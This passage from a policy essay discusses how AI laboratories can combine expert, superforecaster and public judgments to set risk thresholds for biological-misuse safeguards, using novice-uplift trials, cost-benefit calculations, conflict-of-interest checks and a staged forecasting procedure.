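Discussion also produces the reasons behind a forecast. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people they don't know. If an executive knows which assumption a forecast depends on, she can ask someone to test that assumption.

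### Agreeing in advance what a trial would mean

A laboratory can also ask both groups what they would conclude from a future result. Parry and colleagues did this by asking respondents to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models.

| Novices who succeed with AI | Median forecast of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% (against 5% without AI) | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Every group of respondents gave higher forecasts when the success rate was higher, so people who disagree about today's risk still agree about which evidence would be worrying.

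A board could use answers like these to turn a limit on risk into a limit on a trial result. Suppose it decides that a yearly outbreak risk above 0.5% is too high. That is halfway between 0.3% and 0.7%, so the matching success rate is about halfway between 5% and 25%, or 15%. The board could then commit to stronger safeguards unless a trial rules out a success rate of 15%. With 77 novices using AI, as in the first trial, five or fewer successes would rule it out by the usual statistical standard, but six would not. Four people in that group succeeded, so the mid-2025 models would have passed.

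A rule like this answers Mowshowitz's question about what score would change Anthropic's verdict. Virologists and superforecasters also don't have to agree on the chance of success, because the trial measures it. They still have to estimate the consequences of success, and any error in that estimate becomes an error in the rule.

The forecasts have limits as a basis for policy. They include laboratory accidents. Respondents may also have taken a high success rate as a sign of what all companies' models could do, in which case one company's safeguards might remove only part of the forecast increase.

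The trial is also narrow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns that its results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. The agreement also has to specify the measure, since AI helped more with single steps than with the whole sequence. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, which a trial of novices can't show.

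Trials are slow and expensive too, and Murray and colleagues note that the results soon become obsolete. One solution is for the company to add temporary safeguards when a model scores high on a quick test, then use a trial to decide whether to keep them. The company would have to accept a few months of possibly unnecessary safeguards, but it wouldn't have to guess what a high score means in a laboratory.

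Each trial would also supply new test questions for weighting experts by performance. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before studies of how much AI helps people with cyberattacks, which would give security experts a similar track record. Several trials in different fields would be far more useful than many questions about a single trial.

### Can generalists judge technical questions about AI?

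Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that superforecasters' skill would extend to problems as new and technical as estimating how an LLM affects one step of a cyberattack. The tournament's results support that doubt for AI progress, where experts assigned the actual outcomes two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress will also underestimate the risks that depend on it.

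The best argument for generalists is that most questions about misuse aren't purely technical. Forecasting the laboratory trial required judging how often beginners fail, and superforecasters judged this best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found superforecasters and domain experts equally accurate across the 38 questions that have resolved.

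Each argument is right about a different part of the question. A laboratory should rely on AI experts and past trends to predict what models will be able to do, and give superforecasters more weight in predicting how people will perform with those models. If a model already exists, the laboratory can measure its capabilities instead of predicting them, which removes the part of the question on which generalists have done worst.

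### Does the cost of a mistake favour the more worried group?

It may seem prudent to follow whichever group is more worried, because a missing safeguard could contribute to an epidemic, while a needless one wastes money and hinders some research. Jackson and colleagues give a further reason, which is that risk models include only some of the ways an attack could happen, and many of the models' totals may therefore be closer to a minimum than to a best guess. They suggest that setting thresholds may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

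The main objection is that the difference in costs already determines where the line is. A safeguard is worth adopting when the risk is above

cost of the safeguard / (share of the risk it removes × harm)

Suppose a company's safeguard costs $20 million a year and removes 1% of the risk of an epidemic that would do $1 trillion of damage. The safeguard is worth its cost if the probability of the epidemic is above $20 million / (0.01 × $1 trillion), or 0.2% a year. If the epidemic would do twice as much damage, this threshold falls to 0.1%. A company that lowers the threshold because the harm is terrible, and also chooses the highest forecast for the same reason, counts the harm twice.

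Following the most worried group also gives people a reason to exaggerate, and consulting more groups can only raise the laboratory's risk estimate. These objections are strong when the forecasts are complete. When a forecast leaves out known routes to harm, it is better to add an estimate for those routes that others can see and challenge.

A better argument for caution is that some decisions cannot be reversed. Anthropic could loosen its biology filters after finding that they blocked too much, but no company can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. If the groups disagree and better evidence is coming, a temporary safeguard lets the laboratory choose either option later. This justifies a delay with an end date, but not always deferring to the most worried group.

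### People with something at stake

The people who know most about a danger often have a stake in how it is judged, and they may influence a decision in ways that others don't notice. A company that pays all its advisers has this problem even with outsiders. Excluding everyone with a stake would protect the result from this bias, but it would have kept Fouchier out of the debate about his own laboratory, whose safeguards he understood better than his critics did.

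Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on test questions only partly corrects for self-interest. A forecaster has no reason to slant her answer about salmonella in ground beef, so her honesty on such questions doesn't show how she would answer one that affects her funding.

Participants in the workshop wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it. They also wanted no organisation to both work for a developer and audit that developer. Jackson and colleagues also suggest research into assigning evaluators at random, so that a company could not choose a lenient one.

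For forecasts, a laboratory could keep experts who have a stake in the decision in the discussion, where their knowledge is most useful, and calculate the final average with and without their forecasts. If both averages fall on the same side of the decision threshold, the conflict of interest doesn't change the decision. Otherwise, whoever makes the decision should know that it depends on the forecasts of people with a stake in it.

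### What say should the public have?

The public has the strongest claim to a say in how much risk is acceptable. People who would die in an epidemic haven't agreed to the risk and may gain little from the product that adds to it. They may also care about things that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether a risk is voluntary and who controls it.

Relying on outsiders raises practical objections. The public's estimates of extinction risk changed enormously with the wording of the question, and much of the evidence on biological threats is too dangerous to publish. Jackson and colleagues report that broad participation can make a process more legitimate but also slower and more open to strategic pressure.

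These objections mostly concern asking the public for probabilities, which isn't necessary. Both experts and superforecasters were far more accurate than educated members of the public on the tournament's resolved questions, so the public's forecasts would add little. The public's values matter in setting the limit on acceptable risk. Legislators or a regulator could set that limit after public consultation, and forecasters could then estimate whether a model exceeds it.

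Keeping the two tasks apart also protects the public from a misuse of expertise. Wright and colleagues recall that in the early 1990s, British politicians reassured a frightened public by selectively using experts' predictions about whether people could catch "mad cow disease" from beef. The experts predicted the later deaths poorly. A published limit would have let people ask whether the risk was acceptable even if the reassuring forecast was wrong.

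### The procedure with the best support

The evidence favours combining the methods in sequence. First, a public authority, or the company's board until one exists, sets a numerical limit on risk. The laboratory then asks domain experts, AI experts and superforecasters for private forecasts with ranges, has them question one another's reasons, and asks them to forecast again. If every group's forecasts fall on the same side of the limit, the laboratory can act without deciding how much weight to give each group.

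If insiders and outsiders disagree, the laboratory should find the link that causes the disagreement, record each group's conditional forecasts, and then test it. Until the results arrive, it should give the groups equal weight and average their whole distributions, which for a single probability means taking the arithmetic mean. It should switch to weighting forecasters by performance once they have a record across several unrelated trials, since one trial with twelve linked questions isn't enough.

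The best-supported part of this procedure is asking for ranges and combining them properly, which is backed by hundreds of checked answers, though in fields other than AI misuse. Advance agreement about trials has worked once, in a survey, but no company is known to have tied a decision to it. The benefits of assigning links to groups and of having superforecasters question experts are plausible but mostly untested.

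No trial can settle the dispute over extinction, so the laboratory has to decide how much credence to give each group. Under the 0.2% threshold, the safeguard is worth its cost if the experts' 1% estimate has more than about a one-in-five chance of being the better one. The laboratory has reason to put that chance below even, because there were few experts and because of how the organisers recruited them. Putting it below one in five would require confidence that superforecasters' skill at short-run forecasts extends to an event that nobody has had a chance to learn about.
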